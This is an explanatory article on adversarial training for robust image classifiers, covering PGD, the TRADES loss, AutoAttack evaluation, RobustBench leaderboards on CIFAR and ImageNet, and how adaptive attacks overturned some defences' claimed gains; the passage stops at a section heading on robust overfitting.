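# Adversarial training with generated data and large networks: how the most robust image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are made

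## What is l-infinity robustness, and how are robust classifiers trained and tested?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "truck" or "frog". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Someone who knows the network can make it return a wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that no person would notice. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues gave an early account in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They were puzzled that networks could do well on new test images but fail on images that looked identical to them. They tentatively suggested that the failing inputs are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

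An attacker can exploit this weakness with one gradient calculation per image, using the "fast gradient sign method" that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The method finds whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture increases the network's error, then moves every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that does. A maxout network, a design of that period, misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reproduces the 2014 paper's best-known picture, a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change too small to see.

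A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy. For comparison, the results published with the RobustBench software include one network with ordinary training, which has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% on CIFAR-10.

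Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted. It trains the network on images that a program attacks again at every step. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most robust classifiers combine it with large networks and tens or hundreds of millions of extra training images from a generative model. On ImageNet, they combine it with newer network designs and long training.

### How much the attacker may change

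A digital image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, that give the strength of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR image is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 numbers. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

The l-infinity limit caps the change to each number separately. If δ is the list of changes, its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry, and the attacker may use any δ whose norm is at most ε. The convention is ε = 8/255 on CIFAR, about 3% of the colour range, and 4/255 on ImageNet, about 1.6%. The attack is powerful because it can change every number by the full ε at once. If a classifier's score for "panda" were a weighted sum of the inputs, moving each input by ε against the sign of its weight would lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Thousands of invisible changes would then add up to a large drop in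 the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hypothesised that real networks behave linearly enough for this to work on them too.

| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Test images | Numbers per image | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 3,072 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 3,072 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation set) | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | 4/255 |

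A threat model states what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. Here the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). Croce and colleagues take their values of ε from earlier papers, which aimed to keep the change small enough that the true label stays the same. They also acknowledge that resistance to such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in any everyday sense. A slight rotation or a shift in colour can easily exceed the l-infinity limit while leaving the picture's content obvious to a person.

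### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form it still has. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. They put an attacker inside the average:

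$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For each image x with label y, the inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every possible image, no allowed attack could succeed.

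Neither half can be solved exactly for a real network, so the evidence for the method is largely experimental. To test the inner half, Mądry and colleagues took individual images and started an attack from 100,000 random points within the allowed range of each. The attack ended at many peaks of the loss that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. One run therefore finds about as bad a case as many runs do. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

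They used Danskin's theorem to justify the outer half. Under its conditions, one can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and use the gradient of the loss there to lower the worst-case loss. Real networks violate these conditions because their loss has kinks and the attack only approximates the maximum. The argument therefore depends on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

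In the same experiments, networks trained at large ε on the one-step fast gradient sign attack learned to classify only the narrow set of perturbations it produces, and had no robustness to stronger attacks. Networks that were too small, when trained against a strong attack, ended up predicting the same class for every image. Mądry and colleagues explain that a boundary that keeps clear of a box around every point has to bend much more than one that only separates the points, and a small network cannot represent it. Their widened CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under their hardest attack.

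### One training step

The attack in the formula is projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending on its negative. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10. Ten steps of size 2/255 are now usual, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses that setting in a recipe typical of the leading CIFAR-10 classifiers.

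A training step begins with a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images. The program adds a small random change to each image, within the allowed range. It runs the network forward, then uses backpropagation to find how the loss responds to every colour value. Using only the sign of each response, it moves each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the valid colour range back into it, which is called projection. The program runs this cycle, from the forward pass to the projection, ten times.

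If one value in an image is 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, the attack may change it to anything from 112 to 128. If the random start is 117 and the loss keeps rising as the value increases, the first five steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. Ten steps of two levels cover 20 levels, and the interval is only 16 wide, so the attack can reach either end from any starting point. In practice the direction can flip between steps, because the other 3,071 values are changing too.

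After the tenth cycle, the program holds the attacked images fixed, computes the training loss and updates the weights by gradient descent. It then discards the perturbations, because the weights will have changed by the time the same image comes up again and the old perturbation may no longer be harmful. Bartoldson and colleagues also keep a running average of the weights, which smooths out fluctuations between updates.

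### The TRADES loss

Most of the leading CIFAR recipes change the loss in the min-max formula. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an exact decomposition. The images on which an attack succeeds are those that the classifier gets wrong anyway, plus those that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. One can therefore penalise the two kinds of error separately and choose how much weight each deserves. Their method, TRADES, minimises

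$$L\big(f(x),y\big)\;+\;\beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where f(x) is the network's output, p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image and p(x′) the list for the attacked one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they move apart. The term on the left rewards correct answers on clean images. The term on the right penalises any change of prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was right, and so does not need the label at all. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β and allow either order of the two predictions; *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked one first.) The attack also changes slightly, since it now climbs the KL term. That term is flat at the clean image itself, so Zhang and colleagues add a little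 random noise before the first step.

The paper uses an artificial example to show why accuracy and robustness can conflict. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct label switches between two classes every ε. A classifier that has learned this pattern perfectly makes no mistakes on clean points, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can push every point across a switch. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. Increasing β moves training from the first classifier towards the second.

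Zhang and colleagues measured how β affects clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a small residual network and a 20-step PGD attack. Clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy 26.53% at β = 0.1, compared with 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, 83.82% and 49.67% at β = 3, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. Raising β from 3 to 5 therefore lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised robust accuracy by about one. Their theorems cover two-class problems, and the extension to ten classes is a heuristic, so measurements like these are a better guide to choosing β. Zhang and colleagues went on to use 1 or 6, and Bartoldson and colleagues use 5.

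Adversarial training with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network from image to output. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass through the network to update the weights. Each PGD step takes about two, because its backward pass computes gradients only for the image and is equivalent to about one forward pass. Ten steps therefore take 20, and the attack needs one more pass over the clean images for comparison. The TRADES loss then takes six, with two forward passes, one on clean and one on attacked images, and a backward pass through both that is equivalent to four. This brings the total to 27. Most of it is the attack, and every further PGD step adds two.

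### Testing with AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is practically impossible to compute exactly, because that would require checking every allowed change to every test image, a problem that is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead attack the test images and count how many the network still classifies correctly, so a weak attack leads them to overestimate robust accuracy.

For years, researchers who proposed a defence also chose the attack that tested it, including its step size and number of restarts. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested 49 published models with one fixed procedure, AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. For the exception, AutoAttack gave a figure 0.03 points higher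 than the original evaluation, which had run a 200-step PGD variant from 180 different starts and used far more computation. Good evaluation was therefore possible before AutoAttack, but it took effort and some willingness to weaken one's own result. Croce and Hein note that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines sometimes evaluated their defences incorrectly.

They attribute the problem partly to PGD itself. With a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising, so a long run may be hardly stronger than a short one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has a subtler defect. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the right class to almost exactly 1 and makes the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and the network looks robust, an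 effect researchers call gradient masking.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and leaves nothing to tune. Two of them are forms of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and makes 100 of them, pausing at steps 22, 41, 57 and so on to check progress. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point it has found. The APGD-CE form climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other form aims at a chosen wrong class t and climbs the targeted "difference of logits ratio":

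$$\text{DLR}_t = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Here z_y is the raw score of the right class, z_t is that of the target class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the fraction unchanged, so scaling up the scores doesn't weaken this attack as it does one that uses cross-entropy. AutoAttack runs this attack against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

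FAB, the "fast adaptive boundary" attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas APGD maximizes the loss within a fixed limit. FAB approximates the boundary between the right class and a target class with a flat surface and moves towards it. It succeeds if the change it finds is within ε. The last attack, from *Square Attack* (2019) by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, alters square patches at random positions and uses only the scores the network returns, with up to 5,000 queries in AutoAttack. Gradient masking cannot stop it because it uses no gradients.

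Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, and an image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Using several attacks helps because one can fail on many images where another succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, APGD-CE left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while targeted APGD left 41.16%. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, targeted APGD left 32.34% of images correctly classified, and Square Attack left 20.44%. Targeted APGD was the most reliable of the four. It was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on the same model, while each of the others was more than 50 points behind on at least one model.

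### RobustBench's conditions, and what a score proves

RobustBench uses a fixed test, so Croce and colleagues exclude three types of defence that they say usually obstruct the attack without making the classifier much more robust. To be admitted, a classifier's output must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, since otherwise gradient attacks get no information. Its computation must be deterministic, because randomness confuses the attacks and can make it classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. And it must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because backpropagation through such a loop is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may bias the ranking, and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded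 types.

The organisers run AutoAttack on each submission themselves. They also invite attacks designed for a particular model, and AutoAttack gives a warning when its result looks unreliable. If any other attack finds a lower accuracy, the ranking shows it alongside AutoAttack's result.

A robust accuracy of 70% means that the known attacks failed on 70% of the test images, though other changes within ε might still fool the classifier on some of them. An attack result is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound but not raise it. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, image by image, that no change within ε can alter the label. Occasionally the two bounds are close. For one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, there is a proof of at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack brought the upper bound down to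 93.96%, so the true value is between the two. There was nothing comparable for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when Croce and Hein wrote, since the provable defences were well behind adversarial training. The scores of adversarially trained CIFAR networks rest on the failure of attacks so far. That is decent evidence when the attacks are varied and many people have tried, but a better attack could still lower the scores.

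### The networks and the generated images

The standard network in CIFAR robustness research is the WideResNet, from Zagoruyko and Komodakis's *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). It is a stack of blocks, each of which applies two layers of 3-by-3 filters and adds the result to the block's input. The version called WRN-70-16 has 70 layers, is 16 times as wide as the basic design, and has 267 million parameters. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that a 40-layer network 4 times as wide as the basic design was more accurate on both CIFAR benchmarks than a thin one with 1,001 layers.

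A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, treats them as a sequence, and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each patch should draw on every other, instead of sliding filters over the picture. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and report excellent results after pre-training on large amounts of data. ViT-B/2 is the base size with patches of 2 by 2 pixels, so it treats a CIFAR image as 256 patches.

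Like a WideResNet, ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, built from sliding filters, but it borrows features from transformers. Its first layer divides the image into patches. Its later filters are larger (7 by 7) and each work on a single channel, and separate layers mix the channels.

The extra training images for CIFAR come mostly from diffusion models. Researchers add noise to real images and train a network to remove it. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly. DDPM is an early diffusion model and EDM a later one. Researchers judge the generated images by their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from real ones. A pre-trained network turns both sets of images into lists of features, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in their average features and in how the features vary together. A lower FID means a closer match. Bartoldson and colleagues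 obtained an FID of 35.54 when EDM made CIFAR-10 images in five denoising steps, and 1.82 with twenty.

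## Which models lead the rankings, and do their scores hold up?

A WRN-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues leads the CIFAR-10 ranking with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A modified version of the same network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which attacks people have tried.

### The leaders in spring 2026

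RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking listed 98 robust networks on 2 April 2026, and its CIFAR-100 ranking listed 38 on 3 April. The ImageNet figures come from the documentation that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software, as of May 2026. This documentation covers only the 29 robust networks that users can download. All three rankings order networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced.

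The two leading ImageNet entries are Swin-L networks, large transformers that apply attention within small windows of the image. One comes from *MIMIR* (2023) and the other from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with a more accurate one. RaWideResNet is a WideResNet with a revised design.

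| Benchmark | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2 April 2026) | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| | WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100 (3 April 2026) | WRN-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| | WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 42.25% |
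| | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| | WRN-28-10, "decoupled" KL loss | 73.85% | 39.18% |
| | WRN-28-10 | 72.58% | 38.77% |
| ImageNet (May 2026) | Swin-L, *MIMIR* | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | Swin-L, *A Comprehensive Study* | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |

The order of the top ImageNet models is unreliable. Croce and colleagues' example command for an ImageNet evaluation uses 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images, and every ImageNet score in their documentation corresponds to a whole number of images out of 5,000. If the scores do come from 5,000 images, the leader is ahead by only six. Each score would then have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so another sample could easily reorder the first five. The CIFAR-10 leader's position is more secure, because it correctly classifies 212 more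 of the 10,000 test images under attack than the WRN-82-8, the next unmodified network.

None of these rankings has an entry from after 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 networks in July 2026, all published between 2018 and 2024. This doesn't show that progress has stopped, because a network normally enters the ranking only if someone submits it. Some networks outside the ranking have higher reported scores. The developers of one vision transformer report 74.97% on CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% for a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

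### How the CIFAR-10 record rose

The main steps in the record are these, with the figures that RobustBench gave in April 2026:

| Year | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | external | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | external | 91.10% | 65.87% |
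| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues' method reached 44.04% robust accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues' TRADES reached 53.08%. TRADES lowered clean accuracy by about two points, but every later step in the table raised both clean and robust accuracy. The network that reached 59.53% was the first in the table to train on external images.

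Progress then almost stopped between late 2020 and early 2023. The best result from that period that has held up is 66.56%, from a WRN-70-16 with external images in March 2021, only 0.69 points above the 2020 figure. The record rose again when researchers switched to large numbers of images from a better diffusion model.

The leaders differ from the rest of the list in that they trained on added images. The best CIFAR-10 network trained without added images, a WRN-34-20 from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, more than 15 points below the record. A reader can miss this difference in the ranking because its "extra data" column does not count generated images. The column lists the WRN-94-16 as using no extra data, although it trained on 300 million generated images.

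### Modified networks whose scores fell

Croce and colleagues value adaptive attacks, those that someone designs for a particular defence, but point out that they take a lot of time and that nobody can standardise them. They argue that AutoAttack is accurate enough in most cases, given the ranking's entry conditions. Adaptive attacks have cost four modified networks their apparent gains:

| Modified network | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Same network, unmodified |
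|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| WRN-70-16 with a neural-ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

All four beat the unmodified network under AutoAttack, and all four are below it once the adaptive result counts.

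Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a network that has finished adversarial training. Each of its channels, the outputs of one filter, produces values that cluster around an average. They reason that small deviations from this average are so common that they carry little information about the class, while an attacker can still exploit them. So they remove them. One pass over the training set gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. They then insert an operation before every activation function (the simple nonlinear function that follows a layer), which changes each value a as follows:

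$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With α = 0.25, any value within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean becomes the mean. The weights do not change. For the RaWideResNet-70-16, the pass over CIFAR-10 took 102 seconds. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.07% to 72.08%, a record at the time, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.27% to 93.24%.

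The operation also hides information from gradient attacks. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Incoming values of 0.20 and 0.21 both become 0, so the derivative there is zero. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along each path through the network, so a single zero removes that path's contribution to the gradient. Raising the value from 0.20 to 0.26 would make the output jump from 0 to 0.26, but the gradient at 0.20 does not reflect this jump. If the channel's values followed a bell curve, about a fifth of them would lie in this flat band. The network applies the operation before every activation function.

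Amini and colleagues knew that the flat band produces zero gradients, which would stop the network from learning, so they added the operation after training. But they measured robustness with AutoAttack, whose strongest components rely on the same gradients. They also chose α by looking for high accuracy under APGD with little loss of clean accuracy. This could favor a setting that hinders APGD without making the network harder to fool.

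An attacker can get around the flat band with "backward pass differentiable approximation". The attack runs the real network forwards, including the MeanSparse operation, but on the backward pass it replaces that operation's derivative with the derivative of a similar smooth function. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1, would be a natural choice because MeanSparse never moves a value by more than ασ. RobustBench attributes the scores of 73.10% and 68.94% to both forms of APGD run with this kind of approximation.

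The new attack lowered the WRN-94-16's score by the equivalent of 218 test images. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, had not closed that gap, evidently because its 5,000 random queries per image were too few.

The gain reported for MeanSparse on ImageNet has not held up either. Amini and colleagues reported that MeanSparse raised a ConvNeXt-L from 58.48% to 59.64% under AutoAttack, which would have been the best ImageNet score at the time. Croce and colleagues now list the ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse at 58.22%, slightly below the original network. MeanSparse no longer shows a gain on any benchmark in the rankings. The higher figures are still cited, however. Bunzel, for example, calls the MeanSparse version of the WRN-94-16 the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives its score as 75.28%.

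The neural-ODE defence failed under a simpler attack. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) adds a block to a WRN-70-16 trained with external images. The block computes its output by following a differential equation towards a stable point, which should shrink small differences between inputs. Under AutoAttack, the block appeared to raise the network's score from 66.56% to 71.28%. Had that result held up, it would have remained the CIFAR-10 record until 2024, excluding MeanSparse.

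One test of the defence was a transfer attack, which ran APGD on the original network, without the block, and gave the resulting images to the defended network. Adding these images to AutoAttack's lowered robust accuracy to 64.20%. A transfer attack needs no gradients from the block. It works when images that fool the original network also fool the defended one, which is likely when the two share most of their layers.

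Further attacks cut an older defense's AutoAttack score by more than half. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020) proposes a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so its output jumps whenever the set of largest activations changes. A DenseNet-121 with this design has 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. One extra restart of APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced that to 7.40%.

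AutoAttack's built-in warning caught some of these cases. RobustBench marks AutoAttack's results as potentially unreliable for the neural-ODE and k-winners networks, but not for MeanSparse. MeanSparse also meets the ranking's entry conditions, because it is deterministic, solves no optimisation problem, and has generally non-zero gradients, which vanish only inside the band. The entry conditions and the warning together can therefore miss a masked gradient, and finding this one required somebody to examine how the operation worked.

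### Mixtures of a robust and an accurate network

*MixedNUTS* (2024) instead aims to reduce errors on clean images, which adversarially trained networks make more often than ordinary ones. It combines one network of each kind by applying a nonlinear formula to their outputs, without further training. An attacker can almost always change the ordinary network's answer, so the mixture stays robust only where the adversarially trained network is confident enough to outweigh the ordinary one.

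The benefit of MixedNUTS is clearest on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is 83.08%, 7.86 points above the leading WRN-70-16, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, 0.86 points below. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 95.19%, about two points above the plain WRN-70-16, and its robust accuracy is 69.71%, about one point below. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy of 81.48% is the highest of any network in the documentation.

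These robust accuracies already include an adaptive test. A version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture lowered MixedNUTS's score from 70.08% to 69.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.91% to 41.80% on CIFAR-100. These drops are small compared with those of MeanSparse, and the MixedNUTS paper itself reported them. The paper also does not claim that the mixture is more robust than the robust network within it, so a better attack would have less to disprove.

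*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2024) describes a related method that adds a third, "mixing" network to adjust the balance between the robust and accurate networks for each image. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy, about two points higher than MixedNUTS on clean images and three points lower under attack. On CIFAR-10 the two methods have almost equal clean accuracy, but adaptive smoothing is 1.65 points less robust. RobustBench lists no lower robust accuracy for adaptive smoothing from any other attack.

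### Plain adversarially trained networks

Scores have held up much better for networks that use only ordinary layers and get their robustness from training. Four of the five CIFAR-10 leaders are of this kind, and no known evaluation has given any of them a lower score than AutoAttack did.

The researchers who trained eleven other CIFAR-10 networks, most of them large WideResNets from 2020 and 2021, had also tested them with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. Adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered the networks' scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points, or one to 13 images out of 10,000. The score of the WRN-70-16 that held the record in 2020 fell by one image.

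AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which is every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100. MALT, an attack that Melamed and colleagues published in 2024, chooses its target classes by how the scores change near the image, so it can find adversarial images that AutoAttack misses. On CIFAR-100, the robust accuracy of the leading WRN-70-16 fell from 42.67% to 42.66% under MALT, a difference of one image, and that of a WRN-28-10 fell from 38.83% to 38.77%, a difference of six.

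Most of the older scores have also held up over time. In late 2020, RobustBench listed more than 40 robust CIFAR-10 networks, led by the one with 65.87%. By April 2026, after more than five years of open invitations to beat AutoAttack, only the k-winners network had a lower score. The others were simple enough in design that no submitted attack had lowered their 2020 scores.

This record is good evidence, but it may make the networks look somewhat more robust than they are. The ranking changes only if someone attacks a particular network and reports the result, and few people will spend weeks on a network from 2019 that no longer leads a ranking. Thorough attacks on large networks also take a lot of computing time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, needed 5.4 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images with the MeanSparse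 Swin-L. At that rate, the 5,000-image ImageNet test takes more than a day for one network, and trying any new attack would add to that time.

### A claim of 76.4% from June 2026

The claim in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* is about the last layer of the network. An ordinary classifier ends in a fully connected layer, which scores each class by multiplying the image's features by that class's weights and adding up the products. Wang argues that these scores react too strongly to small changes in the features. Wang's modified network instead stores a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class and chooses the class whose prototype is nearest.

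Distance alone separates the classes less well, so each prototype is a learned mixture of two averages. One is a running average over the class's training images, and the other is an average over the images in the current batch that the old layer assigns to the class. Wang freezes the published network and adversarially trains only the new classifier on top of it.

| Original network | Benchmark | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
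|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Leading CIFAR-100 recipe | CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 43.1% |
| *MIMIR* | ImageNet | 58.3% | 60.6% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%, a larger loss than MeanSparse or MixedNUTS caused.

Wang acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that the old layer selects a single class, so a tiny change to an image can switch that class and abruptly move the prototypes. Ordinary gradients don't reflect this jump. An earlier version that used only the batch averages looked robust but was not, because images that fooled the old layer also fooled the new classifier. For the final version, Wang attacks two stand-ins with usable gradients, the original classifier and a smoothed copy of the new one, then tests the real network on the resulting images and with Square Attack. This is a serious attempt at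 an adaptive test, and it includes the kind of transfer attack that exposed the neural-ODE defence.

Wang's test is still less thorough than the ranking's. Wang used 2,500 CIFAR test images and 40 attack steps, whereas RobustBench uses all 10,000 images and AutoAttack's gradient attacks take 100 steps. The original WRN-94-16 scores 74.1% under Wang's test and 73.71% in the ranking. The difference could come from the smaller sample, the weaker attack, or both. In Wang's sample, the claimed gain of 2.3 points is about 57 more images classified correctly.

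The robustness score also depends on how the attacks are combined. Wang defines the worst case as the lowest accuracy under any single attack. AutoAttack is stricter because it counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools 24% of the images and another fools a partly different 24%, the lowest accuracy is 76%, but both attacks fail on fewer than 76% of the images.

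Because the prototypes include an average over the current batch, the label for one image can also depend on which other images the network processes with it. A longer attack would not solve this problem. RobustBench's definition of robust accuracy assumes that each image has one answer. An attacker who could choose the other images in the batch would have another way to attack, and a user who classified one image at a time might get different results from those in the paper.

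The gains could be real, but 2.3 points is about as much as the WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse lost under an attack that approximated its gradient properly, and this defence can obstruct gradients in more ways than MeanSparse can. Until independent researchers have attacked it on the full test set, 73.71% is the better-supported record.

### What a surviving score establishes

If a plain network has held up against AutoAttack, MultiTargeted, MALT and years of public exposure, a modestly better attack is unlikely to lower its score by several points. These attacks differ in their losses, their targets and how they use gradients, yet nearly all of them fail on the same images. This supports comparing training recipes whose scores are several points apart. A lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that one recipe is better, because sampling error is a bigger problem at that scale than undiscovered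 attacks.

Only a proof can set a lower bound on robust accuracy. One entry in the CIFAR-10 ranking, a five-layer network from 2020, has a published guarantee; the others, including the WRN-94-16, do not. The five-layer network's robust accuracy is proven to be at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so AutoAttack overestimates it by at most 40 images in 10,000. But this network is small, its training was designed to make the proof easy, and it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

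All the attacks also search for one bad change at a time, mostly by following gradients. If they share a weakness, it would raise every score in the ranking and leave the order looking sound. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* provides some independent evidence, since it treats neither AutoAttack nor PGD as ground truth and uses a measure that involves no attack. The measure checks whether the parts of an image to which a network is most sensitive coincide with edges and other visible structure, as they tend to in robust networks. Across 38 systems, including vision-language models as well as ordinary classifiers, it put about 84% of pairs in the same order as attack-based tests did. This gives some support to the broad order of the rankings, but the measure is much too coarse to decide between 73.71% and 76.4%, and no general theory yet explains the link between this alignment and robustness.

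## Why does adversarial training need more data than ordinary training?

An ordinary image classifier's accuracy on new images usually holds steady or improves slightly even when training continues after it fits every training image, so researchers tend to train for as long as they can. But after a certain point, an adversarially trained classifier keeps becoming more robust on the training images while losing robustness on the test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call this "robust overfitting" in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

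### Robust overfitting

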